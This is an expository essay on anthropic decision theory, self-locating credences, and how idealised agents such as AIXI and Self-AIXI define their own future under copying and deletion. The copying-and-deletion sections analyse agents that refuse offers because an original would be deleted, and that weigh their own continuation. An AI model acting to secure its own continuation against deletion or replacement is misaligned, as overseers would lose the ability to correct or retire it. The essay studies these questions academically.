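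Under anthropic decision theory, an agent treats its decision as linked to that of any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected value using the ordinary probability of each world. Armstrong defends the theory on practical grounds, claiming that agents that follow it can make gains that others miss. The linking is self-confirming, so some beliefs such as "that agent and I decide together" can be useful without being false, because holding them helps to make them true. But two causal agents who each expect the other to choose independently also hold a self-confirming belief. Self-confirmation therefore does not determine which linking to adopt, and the agents still have to compare the gains from each.

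### Credences that encode goals

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) offers an explanation of why a change in what Beauty values can have the same effect as a change in her probabilities. The explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty about one's position.

Suppose somebody wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. In each possible world this person wakes at exactly one time that morning, and a biological process determines when. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating, because anyone else could also wonder when the person woke and be right or wrong about it. Adlam calls the uncertainty pure in a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil receives a credible message that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, with experiences just like his own. The recipient now doubts whether he is Dr Evil or the duplicate. Both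 exist in the same world, and no physical process determined which of them he is, so an outsider who knew everything about both men would have no uncertainty left.

One way to defend a probability is to show that people who bet on it do well. A gambler who wants to maximise long-run winnings on a loaded die still has to roll it many times to learn which probabilities achieve that. In a pure case, the gamblers only have to decide how much each indistinguishable observer's winnings matter. If observer i's winnings have weight cᵢ, the probabilities that best serve this goal are pᵢ = cᵢ / Σcᵢ, and no experiment could change them.

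Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. While someone sleeps, scientists make five copies of her and destroy the original. They number the copies 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, keep them in comas for a year, and feed each in proportion to her number. Each copy then wakes and, before noticing her weight, bets on which number she has. If every copy's winnings matter equally, they should all bet on 1, because two of the five will win. But they might care more about the heavier copies, on the principle that more is better. If the copies' masses are proportional to their numbers, the copy with number 10 has 10/18 of the total mass and the two with number 1 have 2/18 between them, so all five should bet on 10.

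The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. A person can reasonably bet that they are not one, since a brain that dissolves in a moment could not use the winnings from betting that it is. Adlam concludes that a pure self-locating credence works like what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls a "caring measure", and that rationality does not dictate what people care about. Opponents hold as a matter of principle that someone should give equal credence to being each of a set of indistinguishable observers. Adlam replies that the corresponding principle for ordinary probabilities gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, so it is a poor candidate for a basic rule of reason.

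If this is right, it removes the problem Hutter's method had with two cameras that have recorded identical images, because there were no correct odds between their addresses to find. But the argument applies only to observers whose experiences are exactly alike, and the pragmatic position needs it to cover more cases. A robot that waves an arm and watches which machine responds has ordinary evidence about which machine it controls, and its preferences can't change which arm moves.

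The two button problems also differ in how freely the agent can choose her credence. In One Button Per Agent, both agents exist, and if nothing distinguishes them, p is a pure credence that the agent may set to suit her goals. Her goals count every unit equally, whoever creates or destroys it, so equal weights suit them and she should not press. In One Button Per World, only one of the agents exists. The agent may have some freedom in deciding whether her observations rule out world 2, but which world is real is a matter of fact, and if she gets it wrong she can destroy 50 units.

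### Choosing beliefs to get the best policy

If an agent may choose some of its beliefs about where it is, it might choose them to repair its decision theory. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the player. A player who gives probability one half to being the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because inside the simulation that choice makes the predictor put in the million. The expected advantage of taking one box over two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any probability above 1 in 1,001 would be enough to favor one box.

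Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigated how far this repair extends. They considered an agent whose policy affects the behaviour of other things in its world, such as predictors and near-copies, whether or not anyone runs a simulation. When the agent takes all these dependences into account in advance, one policy, or several tied ones, will look best. They proved that if the dependences are smooth (differentiable), a causal agent can always adopt self-locating beliefs that make such a policy acceptable to it. Roughly, the more strongly something responds to a small change in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that thing. Infinitely many sets of credences satisfy the conditions, which fits Adlam's view that no single set is correct.

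In one of their examples, the police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank, and each must choose whether to testify against the other. Dorothea scores 3 if both stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. She reasons much as Dorothea does, but not exactly. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Over the two choices, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

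With these beliefs, causal decision theory permits three policies, because a causal agent that expects to follow any one of them has no reason to deviate from it. Staying silent with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19 points, the most of any possible policy. Always testifying is worth 2.08. Staying silent with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the least of any possible policy. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is permitted, but the agent needs something else to make it choose that policy over the other two.

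Even this guarantee fails when the dependence has jumps. For instance, a predictor might treat a player who is certain to take one box quite differently from one who is 99.9% certain. Cooper and colleagues proved that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal agent. They count beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no credence to being in situations that have no chance of arising.

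Judging beliefs by what they earn is also risky. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a game in which the belief that earns the most is plainly false. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of the other awakenings, and each time presses Left or Right. At the end she receives $200 if she never pressed Right, $300 if she pressed it once, nothing if she pressed it twice, and $100 if she pressed it three times. She assumes that she presses the same button on the other two occasions, whichever it is. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing it now raises her payment from nothing to $100. As a causal agent, she therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

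Conitzer then adds a biased coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, the game goes ahead as before, and if it lands tails, Beauty receives $100 for each press of Left. She wakes three times either way, so nobody disputes that she should be 99% confident of heads. With that belief she still presses Right, and her expected payment is 0.99 × $100 = $99. If she gets the figures backwards and is 99% confident of tails, she presses Left, and her expected payment is 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201. Her mistake more than doubles her expected payment without making tails any more likely. An agent that selected all its beliefs by their results would end up with false beliefs about coins to make up for a flaw in how it makes decisions.

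Conitzer does find a class of games in which payoffs are a better guide. In these "additive" games, each choice adds its own amount to the total regardless of the others. He proved that a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises the expected total in such games, while a halfer sometimes fails to. For example, suppose Beauty earns 3 for each press of Left after heads and 2 for each press of Right after tails. A halfer presses Left and can expect 1.5 in total, while a thirder presses Right and can expect 2. But Conitzer judges the choices by their total over all awakenings, and he acknowledges that a halfer could reply that once Beauty is awake, she has no reason to care about the total she would have wanted on Sunday.

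### Useful to whom?

That reply points to the most serious objection to choosing an identity by its usefulness. We need a standard of value to judge an identity useful, and if that standard is the agent's own good, we need to know who the agent is before we can apply it. Suppose the machine offers the selfish Beauties a coupon at 60p. By her own reckoning, the physically selfish one expects to gain 5p by buying, while the psychologically selfish one, by hers, expects to lose 10p. Each has chosen the identity that does best by her own standard. Neither could use her results to persuade the other, because they disagree about whose losses to include. The technician's copy raised the same difficulty for the warehouse robot.

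People who agree on the standard may still disagree about when to apply it. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most of those who take both leave with a thousand. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts these figures and still holds, on the usual causal grounds, that taking both boxes is rational. One-boxers earn more if we compare policies before the prediction, but two-boxers earn more if we compare acts after it. Anyone who takes the pragmatic position must also decide which comparison matters, and they cannot decide this by appealing to usefulness without already favouring one of the comparisons.

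Armstrong gives the best reply, in a footnote. People usually start with a theory of personal identity and deduce from it what a selfish agent should want. Armstrong thinks we should instead start with an agent's preferences and deduce a useful concept of identity from them, and that this concept may differ between agents. On this view, an agent has preferences about how the world goes, and "me" is a convenient name for whatever part of the world those preferences single out.

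For many artificial agents this reply is enough. If a robot values parcels delivered by any machine, its designers can test different identities by counting parcels. A designer can also build a selfish agent without circularity by writing a fixed description of one machine into its goals. Dai describes this option and two others in *Where do selfish values come from?* The second is an agent that values its own perceptions, as AIXI does. The third is an agent that begins by caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations as itself. Of the three, only the agent with the fixed description would choose to stay as it is. But the designer chose that agent's identity when writing the description, and did not choose it for its usefulness to the agent.

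As Dai points out, the reply doesn't explain where the preferences come from. If rival answers to Sleeping Beauty's question are rival preferences, an agent still has to have one of those preferences. Oesterheld is willing to accept this. He suggests that a decision theory may be a starting point that nothing further justifies, like the prior beliefs behind probabilities or the axioms behind theorems. A commenter objected that a starting point nobody can prove may still be right or wrong, depending on how the world is. The objection seems fair for the question of which world is real, but it is harder to apply to what an agent should care about.

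An agent might try to find better preferences by looking for ones it would not want to change. Dai gives the example of an egoist, an agent that values its own perceptions, who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist expects to be either copy with equal probability, the first option is worth 0.5 units in advance and the second is worth 1, so it hopes the copy will be generous. But the copy will also be an egoist and will take the 1 unit, so the original has a reason to change its values before the copying. This kind of selfishness therefore fails the test, as Armstrong would expect, since he thinks agents that can redefine their selfishness will be motivated to do so. The test does not select a replacement, however, because it would be passed equally by an agent devoted to paperclips,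 one devoted to everyone's welfare, and one with a fixed description of machine 7 in its goals.

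## Which future counts as mine: copying, moving and deletion

A planner that maximises its own future reward can leave "own" undefined as long as nobody copies it. The machine that collects its rewards today will collect them tomorrow, so every reasonable definition gives the same total. If a technician copies its memory into a second chassis, two machines have equal claims to be its future, and each collects rewards. Before agreeing to be copied, the planner has to decide whether to count one machine's rewards, the other's, the sum or an average. AIXI's formula doesn't settle this, because it adds up only one reward per cycle.

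Laurent Orseau worked out the consequences of several possible rules in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). In these formal thought experiments, Orseau defined idealised agents that no computer could run and proved what they would choose. The accompanying talk, *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), describes the method, which is to offer a rational agent a reward for an action that also has some other consequence, such as moving its software to a different body. If the agent refuses, that consequence does not preserve its identity, because the agent that would collect the reward is not the one that has to act.

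### Agents in slots

In the multi-slot framework, a slot is a place that can hold and run one agent, such as a computer or a robot body. At each step, every agent outputs an action, the environment copies agents from slot to slot or deletes them, and then it sends each remaining agent an observation that includes a reward. An agent remembers its own actions and observations, but it doesn't know which slot it is in unless an observation reveals it. The environment may respond to an agent's history, its action and the slot numbers, but not to what other agents do. This rules out the jam at the junction, and it lets Orseau avoid the question of how ideal agents should predict one another, which was an open problem at the time.

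Orseau begins with agents that know exactly how the environment works, so their choices depend only on what they count as their future. The mathematics allows many definitions of that future, including some deliberately odd ones. An agent could count the rewards of its first copy, of whichever copies fare worst, of every agent with the same history, or of any agent that has ever output the actions 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 in a row.

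A copy-centred agent values the futures of all its direct copies equally, so if there are two, each counts for a half. Orseau's talk gives two readings of this: the agent cares about every copy, or it expects to become one of them without knowing which. The agent averages over its copies because a sum could be infinite. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, as AIXI's relatives do in general. With γ = 0.9, one point per step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. But if the agent's copies doubled at every step and each earned a point, the terms of the sum would grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step.

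A slot-centred agent values only what happens in one slot. Its designer can fix that slot in advance, or the agent can value whichever slot it occupies now. An agent that values its current slot can have successors that plan for other slots too. Suppose the environment copies it from slot 3 into slots 3 and 5, and both copies see the same thing. The original values only slot 3, but its successor there cannot tell which slot it is in and will plan for both. The original therefore has to choose what is best for slot 3 given that its successor will not favour slot 3.

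### Cut and paste

In Orseau's simpler experiment, the agent can stay or move at each step. If it stays, it receives a reward R′. If it moves, the environment transfers it to the next slot, leaves the old slot empty and gives it a reward R.

Whether the copy-centred agent moves or stays, it has one successor, which faces the same choices. If V is the value of that future, moving is worth R + γV and staying is worth R′ + γV, so the agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. For the slot-centred agent, moving is worth nothing, because it leaves no agent in the slot that counts. It stays as long as R′ is above zero, even if R is a million times as large. AIXI has no notion of slots. In its record, one action brings R and the other R′, and with enough suitable experience it chooses the larger.

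### Copying first and deleting later

The other experiment differs only in that the environment makes the copy before it removes the original. If the agent stays, it receives R′ as before. If it accepts the copying, the copy receives R, while the original remains where it was and receives nothing. One step later, the environment deletes the original, whatever the original does.

Staying for ever is worth R′/(1 − γ). Let V now be the value of accepting every time. Half the weight goes to the new copy, which receives R and then faces the same choice again, and half goes to the original, which receives nothing more:

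V = ½(R + γV) + ½ × 0, so V = R/(2 − γ).

The copy-centred agent therefore accepts only if R/(2 − γ) is greater than R′/(1 − γ), which means

R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

The reward has to exceed R′ + R′/(1 − γ), which is the reward the agent gives up at this step plus the discounted value of an entire future of staying. This threshold is 3R′ with γ = 0.5, 11R′ with γ = 0.9, and 101R′ with γ = 0.99. The slot-centred agent still refuses every offer.

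The copy-centred agent's refusals are a problem for Orseau's test of identity. With γ = 0.9, the agent turns down an offer of 10R′ because one of the two copies has no future, even though it counts both as itself.

The result also depends heavily on the equal weights, which Orseau describes as an arbitrary choice. If the agent gives the doomed original a weight of w and the new copy 1 − w, it accepts when R is greater than R′ × (1/(1 − w) − γ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this threshold is 11R′ again for w = 0.5, about 2.1R′ for w = 0.1, and R′ for w = 0. As w approaches one, the required reward grows without limit, and the agent behaves like a slot-centred one.

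Equal weights make the number of copies matter too. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson imagines faxing a traveller to Mars and having to decide what to do with the original left on Earth. He asks whether making a thousand copies on Mars would help. For a copy-centred agent it would, because the original's weight falls to 1/1,001. With γ = 0.9, the agent accepts anything above about 1.01R′, although the original on Earth is no better off.

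### Weights from similarity

A less arbitrary rule might derive the weights from how closely each future resembles the present agent. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2014) proposes that an agent in mental state a should value pleasure or suffering in another state b roughly in proportion to 2^(−K(b|a)), where K(b|a) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes b from a. As in AIXI, each extra bit halves the weight. The rule needs no list of copies, because it applies to every state of every mind, including other people's. But Leuenberger derives the weights only up to a constant factor, and in Orseau's experiment the original and the new copy differ by a single observation, so the rule doesn't determine whether the original's weight is a half or a tenth.

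*Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) counts copies as the same agent as long as they share a policy. This criterion is enough for cut and paste, since an agent moved to new hardware keeps its policy and therefore its identity. But it does not determine how to combine the two results when one copy is about to receive R and the other faces deletion.

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) gives the original almost no weight. If an agent's welfare consists in its goals and commitments, then two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, and deleting the original after a migration need not frustrate them. If the copies have diverged, deleting one removes whatever only it contained, and the possible harm grows with the difference. Orseau's original has only one observation that the new copy lacks, so on this view little would be lost. But the paper allows that an agent may be committed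 to the survival of its particular instance, and that theories that base welfare on sentience may count each instance separately.

### What the survivor remembers

AIXI acts as if the original's weight were zero, but it does not actually assign the original a weight. Suppose AIXI accepts the copying a hundred times. The environment deletes a hundred originals, each of which received nothing after its last copying and had no further choice that mattered. The one remaining agent has a record in which every copying led to R. As Orseau points out, anyone who asks AIXI whether to accept again is asking a survivor. The programs that best fit a survivor's record predict R, so AIXI accepts whenever R is clearly greater than R′, and it never predicts its own deletion.

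This depends on the record, and in other circumstances AIXI may expect its observations to stop, as Wyeth argued about the anvil. Its probabilities for the next observation then add up to less than one, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it will die. If an agent treats death as zero reward, its choices also depend on where the designer puts zero. Suppose R and R′ are both −1 and γ is 0.9. For a copy-centred agent, staying for ever is then worth −10 and accepting every time is worth about −0.9, so it accepts for the sake of the copies that escape.

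A longer record would not help AIXI find out whether it has copies. Orseau describes an environment that copies every agent at every step, then shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one for each possible sequence of ten 0s and 1s, so an agent that has recorded any such sequence could be one of them.

Orseau's talk puts the problem in human terms. You go to sleep in a grey room, and during the night a machine duplicates you. It moves the left-hand copy to a blue room and the right-hand copy to a red room. In the morning, the person in the blue room gets $100,000, and the person in the red room dies painlessly. Do you accept? Now suppose you have already been through this for 1,000 nights without payment, and have woken in the blue room every morning. Do you accept the paid version now? Would you still accept if you learned that tonight the left-hand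 copy will go to the red room and the right-hand copy to the blue one?

The thousand mornings are weaker evidence than they seem. Each time, the person who woke in the red room remembered the same number of blue mornings as the person who woke in the blue room. Anyone still alive to consider the offer would have the same memories, no matter how many people had died.

A copy-centred person gives each copy half the weight. If the rest of their life is worth L dollars to them, the deal is worth ½(100,000 + L), which is more than L only when L is below 100,000. The 1,000 nights and the switch of rooms don't affect this calculation. Someone who identifies with the left-hand copy should accept the deal at first and refuse it after the switch. But after 1,000 nights, a person might identify with the left-hand copy only because that copy has always woken up in the blue room.

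### Identity by habit

Orseau proved that a similar thing happens to a slot-centred version of AIXI. The agent values only slot 1, but its observations contain no information about slots. So that it at least knows copying is possible, Orseau restricts it to hypotheses in which accepting always produces a copy and deletes the original. In some of these hypotheses, staying keeps the agent in slot 1, but in others the action that looks like staying puts it in slot 2, while accepting puts the rewarded copy in slot 1. When calculating an action's value, the agent counts only the hypotheses in which it has been in slot 1 all along.

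Suppose R and R′ are both 1, γ is 0.9, and somebody forces this agent to accept the copying for a long time. Under every remaining hypothesis, accepting has kept the agent in slot 1 so far. Suppose the hypotheses in which accepting will always do so have a total weight of 0.3, and those in which it will fail at some later step have a total weight of 0.005, which shrinks as the forced copying goes on. The 0.3 includes a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 in which any departure from the habit lands the agent in slot 2. An unending future in slot 1 is worth 10, so continuing to accept is worth at least 0.3 × 10 = 3, while refusing is worth less than (0.3 − 0.01 + 0.005) × 10 = 2.95. The agent therefore keeps accepting. If somebody had forced it to stay instead, it would keep staying for the same reason.

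The theorem covers any computable, deterministic pattern of behaviour, provided the two rewards are equal and the forcing starts at the first step and lasts long enough. With unequal rewards, a bonus for breaking the habit might outweigh the loss. The habit gives the agent no information about where it is, since its observations would be the same in any slot, although Orseau's talk describes the agent's identity as "defined by habituation". Instead, the agent's definition of value excludes every hypothesis in which it is already somewhere else. A copy-centred learner with the same restricted hypotheses does not form such habits, because slot numbers do not affect its calculation. It applies the same threshold as the copy-centred agent that knows its environment.

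### Valuing outcomes

All these agents need a rule for "own" because each maximizes its own reward. The delivery robot that values parcels whichever machine delivers them does not need one. If R and R′ are numbers of parcels and the environment copies first and deletes later, this robot accepts whenever R exceeds R′. AIXI makes the same choice, but the robot can make it knowing that the original has one step left. If the environment did not delete the original and each machine kept delivering R′ parcels per step, the robot would count 2R′ parcels per step. A copy-centred agent rewarded for its own deliveries would average the two machines' deliveries and see no gain from keeping both.

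Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, argues that decision theory never depended on personal identity. The paper is about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, so a person who makes a measurement has successors in many branches. Price starts with somebody who wants a child to be happy at a certain time in the future. This person's bets reveal how much the child's happiness matters to them when they bet. Nothing in the theory changes if we replace the child with a later stage of the bettor. The only "I" the theory requires is the one who is choosing, so creatures that lived so briefly that all their decisions were like deathbed decisions could use it unchanged, as could people who believed that nobody really persists through time.

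A second example involves survival. A man who cares only about the total happiness of three children must choose between giving them 9, 1 and 1 units of happiness and giving them 4 each. He chooses the equal option because its total is 12 rather than 11. Then he learns that he will be reincarnated as one of the children. If he will keep his concern for the whole group, he will still want the larger total. If he will instead acquire the child's own preferences, he already knew that a child with those preferences would exist. The news gives him no reason to choose differently in either case.

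It does so only if it changes what he wants now, so that he weighs each child's happiness by the probability that he will be that child. If he thinks he has a 50% chance of being the first child and a 25% chance of being each of the others, the unequal option is worth 5 to him and the equal one 4. Price accepts that a person could reason this way but denies that rationality requires it. There would be genuine uncertainty if only one of the children would survive and nobody knew which, but the man would face that uncertainty whether or not he was going to be one of them.

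Price's argument supports reading the copy-centred agent as caring about its copies rather than expecting to become one of them. Both copies will exist, and an agent that knows this has no further outcome to be uncertain about. But Price also questions whether caring about copies should mean averaging over them. He imagines that a shark bites off one of his legs and a clinic offers to grow a replacement by cloning the other. He would accept a small risk of ending up with no legs. Then he learns that the clinic clones the whole patient and takes the leg from the clone, who wakes up legless in another ward. He is much less comfortable with this, even when told that the clone is in a branch with very low weight. People normally discount an unlikely misfortune because its victim will probably never exist, and that reason doesn't apply here because the clone certainly will exist.

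The original in Orseau's experiment certainly exists too. A copy-centred agent will sacrifice it for a large enough R, while an agent that refuses to profit at a copy's expense won't for any R. In the debate over many worlds, Hilary Greaves suggested that fairness between people is the wrong comparison when all the people are "me". Price replies that the only relevant "me" is the one making the choice, so the fact that they are all "me" can't be what separates the cases. Like Adlam, he holds that rationality does not dictate what an agent cares about. This seems right, and it means no theorem about copying could show that one of Orseau's agents is the rational one.

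### Agents that want the reward itself

Price's argument does not help an agent built to maximise the reward it receives, because that agent's preferences do mention itself. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes wanting an outcome from wanting an input. Someone who wants there to be ducks in a pond would not be satisfied with a drug that made them believe in the ducks. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs, which is similar to taking the drug. An agent whose goal is a high number on its own input channel has to know which channel that is, and after the agent is copied there are two such channels.

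Copying can also change what such a goal refers to. Another reader in the same discussion compares a reference to oneself with a file offset, a number that marks a position in a computer's storage and picks out different data on a different computer. Likewise, if a program's goal is "reward on this machine's channel", copies on two machines have identical files but different goals. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes how this might happen by mistake, when engineers send a self-interested agent to a new location over a network and fail to delete it from the old one. According to the survey, neither agent could then perfectly control the other. The conflict would disappear if the agents mirrored rewards, which the survey defines as having identical rewards that depend only on objective information they share. For example, if the warehouse rewarded every robot according to one common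 log of deliveries, a robot and its copy would have the same goal.

It may be unclear which kind of goal an agent has learned through training. As long as a robot has only one body, it gets the same rewards whether it has come to value parcels, its own reward channel or the slot it occupies. Adding copying to the training would distinguish these goals, but the engineers would first have to decide which logs to use. Suppose the robot learns to predict the return from each action, as AIQI does. If the engineers train it only on the survivors' logs, accepting the copying appears not to lower the return. If they pool the logs of originals and copies with equal weight, half the entries for "accept" end with no reward, and the average return matches what a copy-centred agent would calculate. The choice of logs would therefore determine which future rewards the robot treats as its own, whether or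 not the engineers had thought about identity.

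## Predicting one's own actions: what it gains and how it fails

However a planner defines its future, the value of an action now depends on what the planner will do later. AIXI assumes it will always choose the best action and has to search for those actions in advance. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking ten steps ahead means examining 4¹⁰ histories, or about a million. If the planner could predict all its choices after the present one, it would have to examine only 2,048.

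### Improving on a prediction of oneself

Self-AIXI, the agent that Catt and colleagues define, saves work in this way. It has two sets of hypotheses. One contains environments ν, as in AIXI, and the other contains policies π that the agent might be following. An environment gains weight when it predicts the latest observation well, and a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's latest action well. After a history h, the value of an action a is

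Q(h, a) = Σ(π) ω(π | h) Σ(ν) w(ν | h) Q(π, ν, h, a)

Here ω and w are the current weights of the policies and environments, and Q(π, ν, h, a) is the agent's expected discounted reward if it takes action a now and then follows π in environment ν. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. It chooses only the present action and predicts the later ones.

Suppose the delivery robot works this way and has reached the ramp. It gives equal weight to two policies, one that stops at the ramp and one that drives straight down. Driving is worth 8 points and stopping is worth 5, so it drives. Only the second policy predicted that, so its weight rises to 1. At the next junction, the robot therefore values the short corridor at 5.9 points instead of 4.85. Each choice is a little better than what the robot predicted it would do, and its next prediction includes the improvement. MuZero learns similarly,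 by training a network to predict the moves that its own search will select. Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-AIXI's expected performance provably converges to that of AIXI under two conditions. First, the set of policies must include the one Self-AIXI actually follows. The second condition concerns the shortfall, the gap between the best achievable value and the value of what the agent predicts it will do. On average, the largest shortfall that any single action could lead to must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions the agent is likely to take, where γ is the discount factor.

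The robot can easily break this second condition. Suppose it starts at the junction, and both policies in its self-model take the long corridor there but differ on what to do at the ramp. It values the short corridor at 4.85 and the long one at 5, so it takes the long one. Because it never reaches the ramp, the weights never change, and it earns 5 points per delivery forever. If it had reached the ramp, it would have driven down, and the short corridor would have earned it 5.9. Its self-model includes the correct policy and correctly predicts everything the robot does, but is wrong about what the robot would do at the ramp, which it never visits.

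Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition would hold for all but some exotic sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved this for the usual simplicity weighting. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never converges to the best policy. The robot would succeed if it planned two steps ahead, because it would then also choose the best action at the ramp, but a longer series of doubtful choices would make it fail again. The guarantee holds without the second condition if the agent plans increasingly far ahead over time.

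### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI's two sets of weights never affect each other. Its actions are evidence about its policy, and its observations are evidence about its environment. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues have a single set of hypotheses, called universes, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. A universe λ gives a probability for the agent's next action as well as for its next observation. When the agent takes action a, the weight of each universe changes to

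w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where ρ(a | h) is the average probability of the action over all universes. A universe that predicted the action gains weight, and so does everything else that universe implies. The agent can therefore learn about the world from what it has just done. Its beliefs about itself and its environment are "coupled", which means that the weight of a universe is not simply the weight of its policy multiplied by the weight of its environment.

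Coupling makes sense when the environment contains agents that resemble the planner. Two AI systems may be alike because they come from the same base model, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem. Simplicity also favours coupling, since the description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of the same length. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the universal simplicity weighting always couples an agent's beliefs to some extent, whichever universal machine is used to define the weighting.

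### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent can gain from coupling. In one version, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

A decoupled agent believes that its own action does not affect the probability q that the other player cooperates. Its expected payoff is 2q if it cooperates and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q if it defects. Defecting is always worth one point more, so the agent defects, even against an exact copy of itself.

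An embedded agent assigns probability α to the other player being its copy, and 1 − α to the other being an unrelated player who cooperates with probability q. Cooperating is evidence that a copy will also cooperate, so it is worth 2 × (α + (1 − α)q). If the agent defects, only an unrelated player might cooperate, so defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − α)q. The difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates whenever α is more than one half. With α = 0.6 and q = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

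Suppose the players meet for ten rounds and each cares only about the points in the current round. The embedded agents start with α = 0.6.

| Players | Points for each after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Two embedded copies | 20 and 20 |
| Two decoupled copies | 10 and 10 |
| One embedded, one decoupled | 9 and 12 |

In the mixed pair, the embedded agent cooperates in the first round and gets nothing. A copy would have cooperated too, so the agent learns that its opponent is not a copy, and it defects in the remaining nine rounds.

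Agents that start out more doubtful can discover that they are copies. Suppose each agent's prior probability that its opponent is a copy, α, is 0.2. Each also believes that 50% of unrelated players would defect in the first round, 30% in both of the first two, and 20% in all of the first three, provided their opponent does the same. Both agents begin by defecting. Because a copy is certain to match the agent's moves and an unrelated player might not, the probability that the opponent is a copy rises to 33% after one round, 45% after two and 56% after three. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But whether copies cooperate also depends on their prior beliefs. If each agent believed that 30% of unrelated players would defect forever, the probability could never rise above about 45%, and the two copies would keep defecting.

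A decoupled agent could earn the same 20 points without any belief about copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe one whose hypotheses include an environment that repeats the agent's move. If that hypothesis has enough weight, the agent cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other player to cooperate. Its reasoning is wrong, since the players move simultaneously and neither move affects the other, but nothing it observes will contradict it. So even cooperation between copies does not strictly require a self-model. However, it is hard to justify giving that hypothesis so much weight when the agent has no idea that the environment contains another program like its own.

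### Fitting inside each other's hypotheses

Like AIQI, these agents need a grain of truth. Each learns to predict the others only if it assigns nonzero probability to the universe it is in. This condition is hard to meet when that universe contains other learning agents.

Suppose robots 7 and 8 meet at the junction every day, where the short corridor still fits only one. Each robot considers only two hypotheses about the other, giving probability 0.1 to its always taking the short corridor and 0.9 to its always taking the long one. The short corridor is then worth 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.31 points, so both enter it and jam. Each is now certain that the other always takes the short corridor, so on the second day both take the long one. Neither hypothesis allows for this switch, because both assume a fixed choice, while the robots' real policies respond to what they see.

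Adding the missing policy to each list may not be enough, because a robot with a longer list has different beliefs and may follow a different policy, which the other robot's list may again leave out. The lists have to be rich enough to contain the agents that reason with them. AIXI's hypotheses don't meet this requirement, because none of them can contain AIXI.

The best-known solution is the reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee also used. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?" A program might query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half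 the time. The definition allows either answer when the probability is exactly one half.

With such an oracle, Meulemans and colleagues constructed a set of universes that includes every computable universe and universes that contain the agents themselves. They designed a second oracle that answers questions about the agents' own prediction model. It stays closer to the usual simplicity weighting, but all the agents must share one prior, and at any given time they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Either oracle also fills a gap in the theory of Self-AIXI, because Catt and colleagues had assumed without proof that the set of policies the agent considers could include its own.

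A grain of truth guarantees good predictions only about what actually happens, so an agent can predict its own behaviour perfectly and still have no good reason for it. If a robot is certain that the short corridor will destroy it, it will never enter and never find out if it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in general environments, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs about the actions they never take.

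### Five dollars or ten

A planner that reasons by proof can go wrong about actions it doesn't take, even if all its beliefs are true. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent, A, must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets whichever it takes. A knows its own program and the rules. It spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A takes the $5 it gets x, and if A takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

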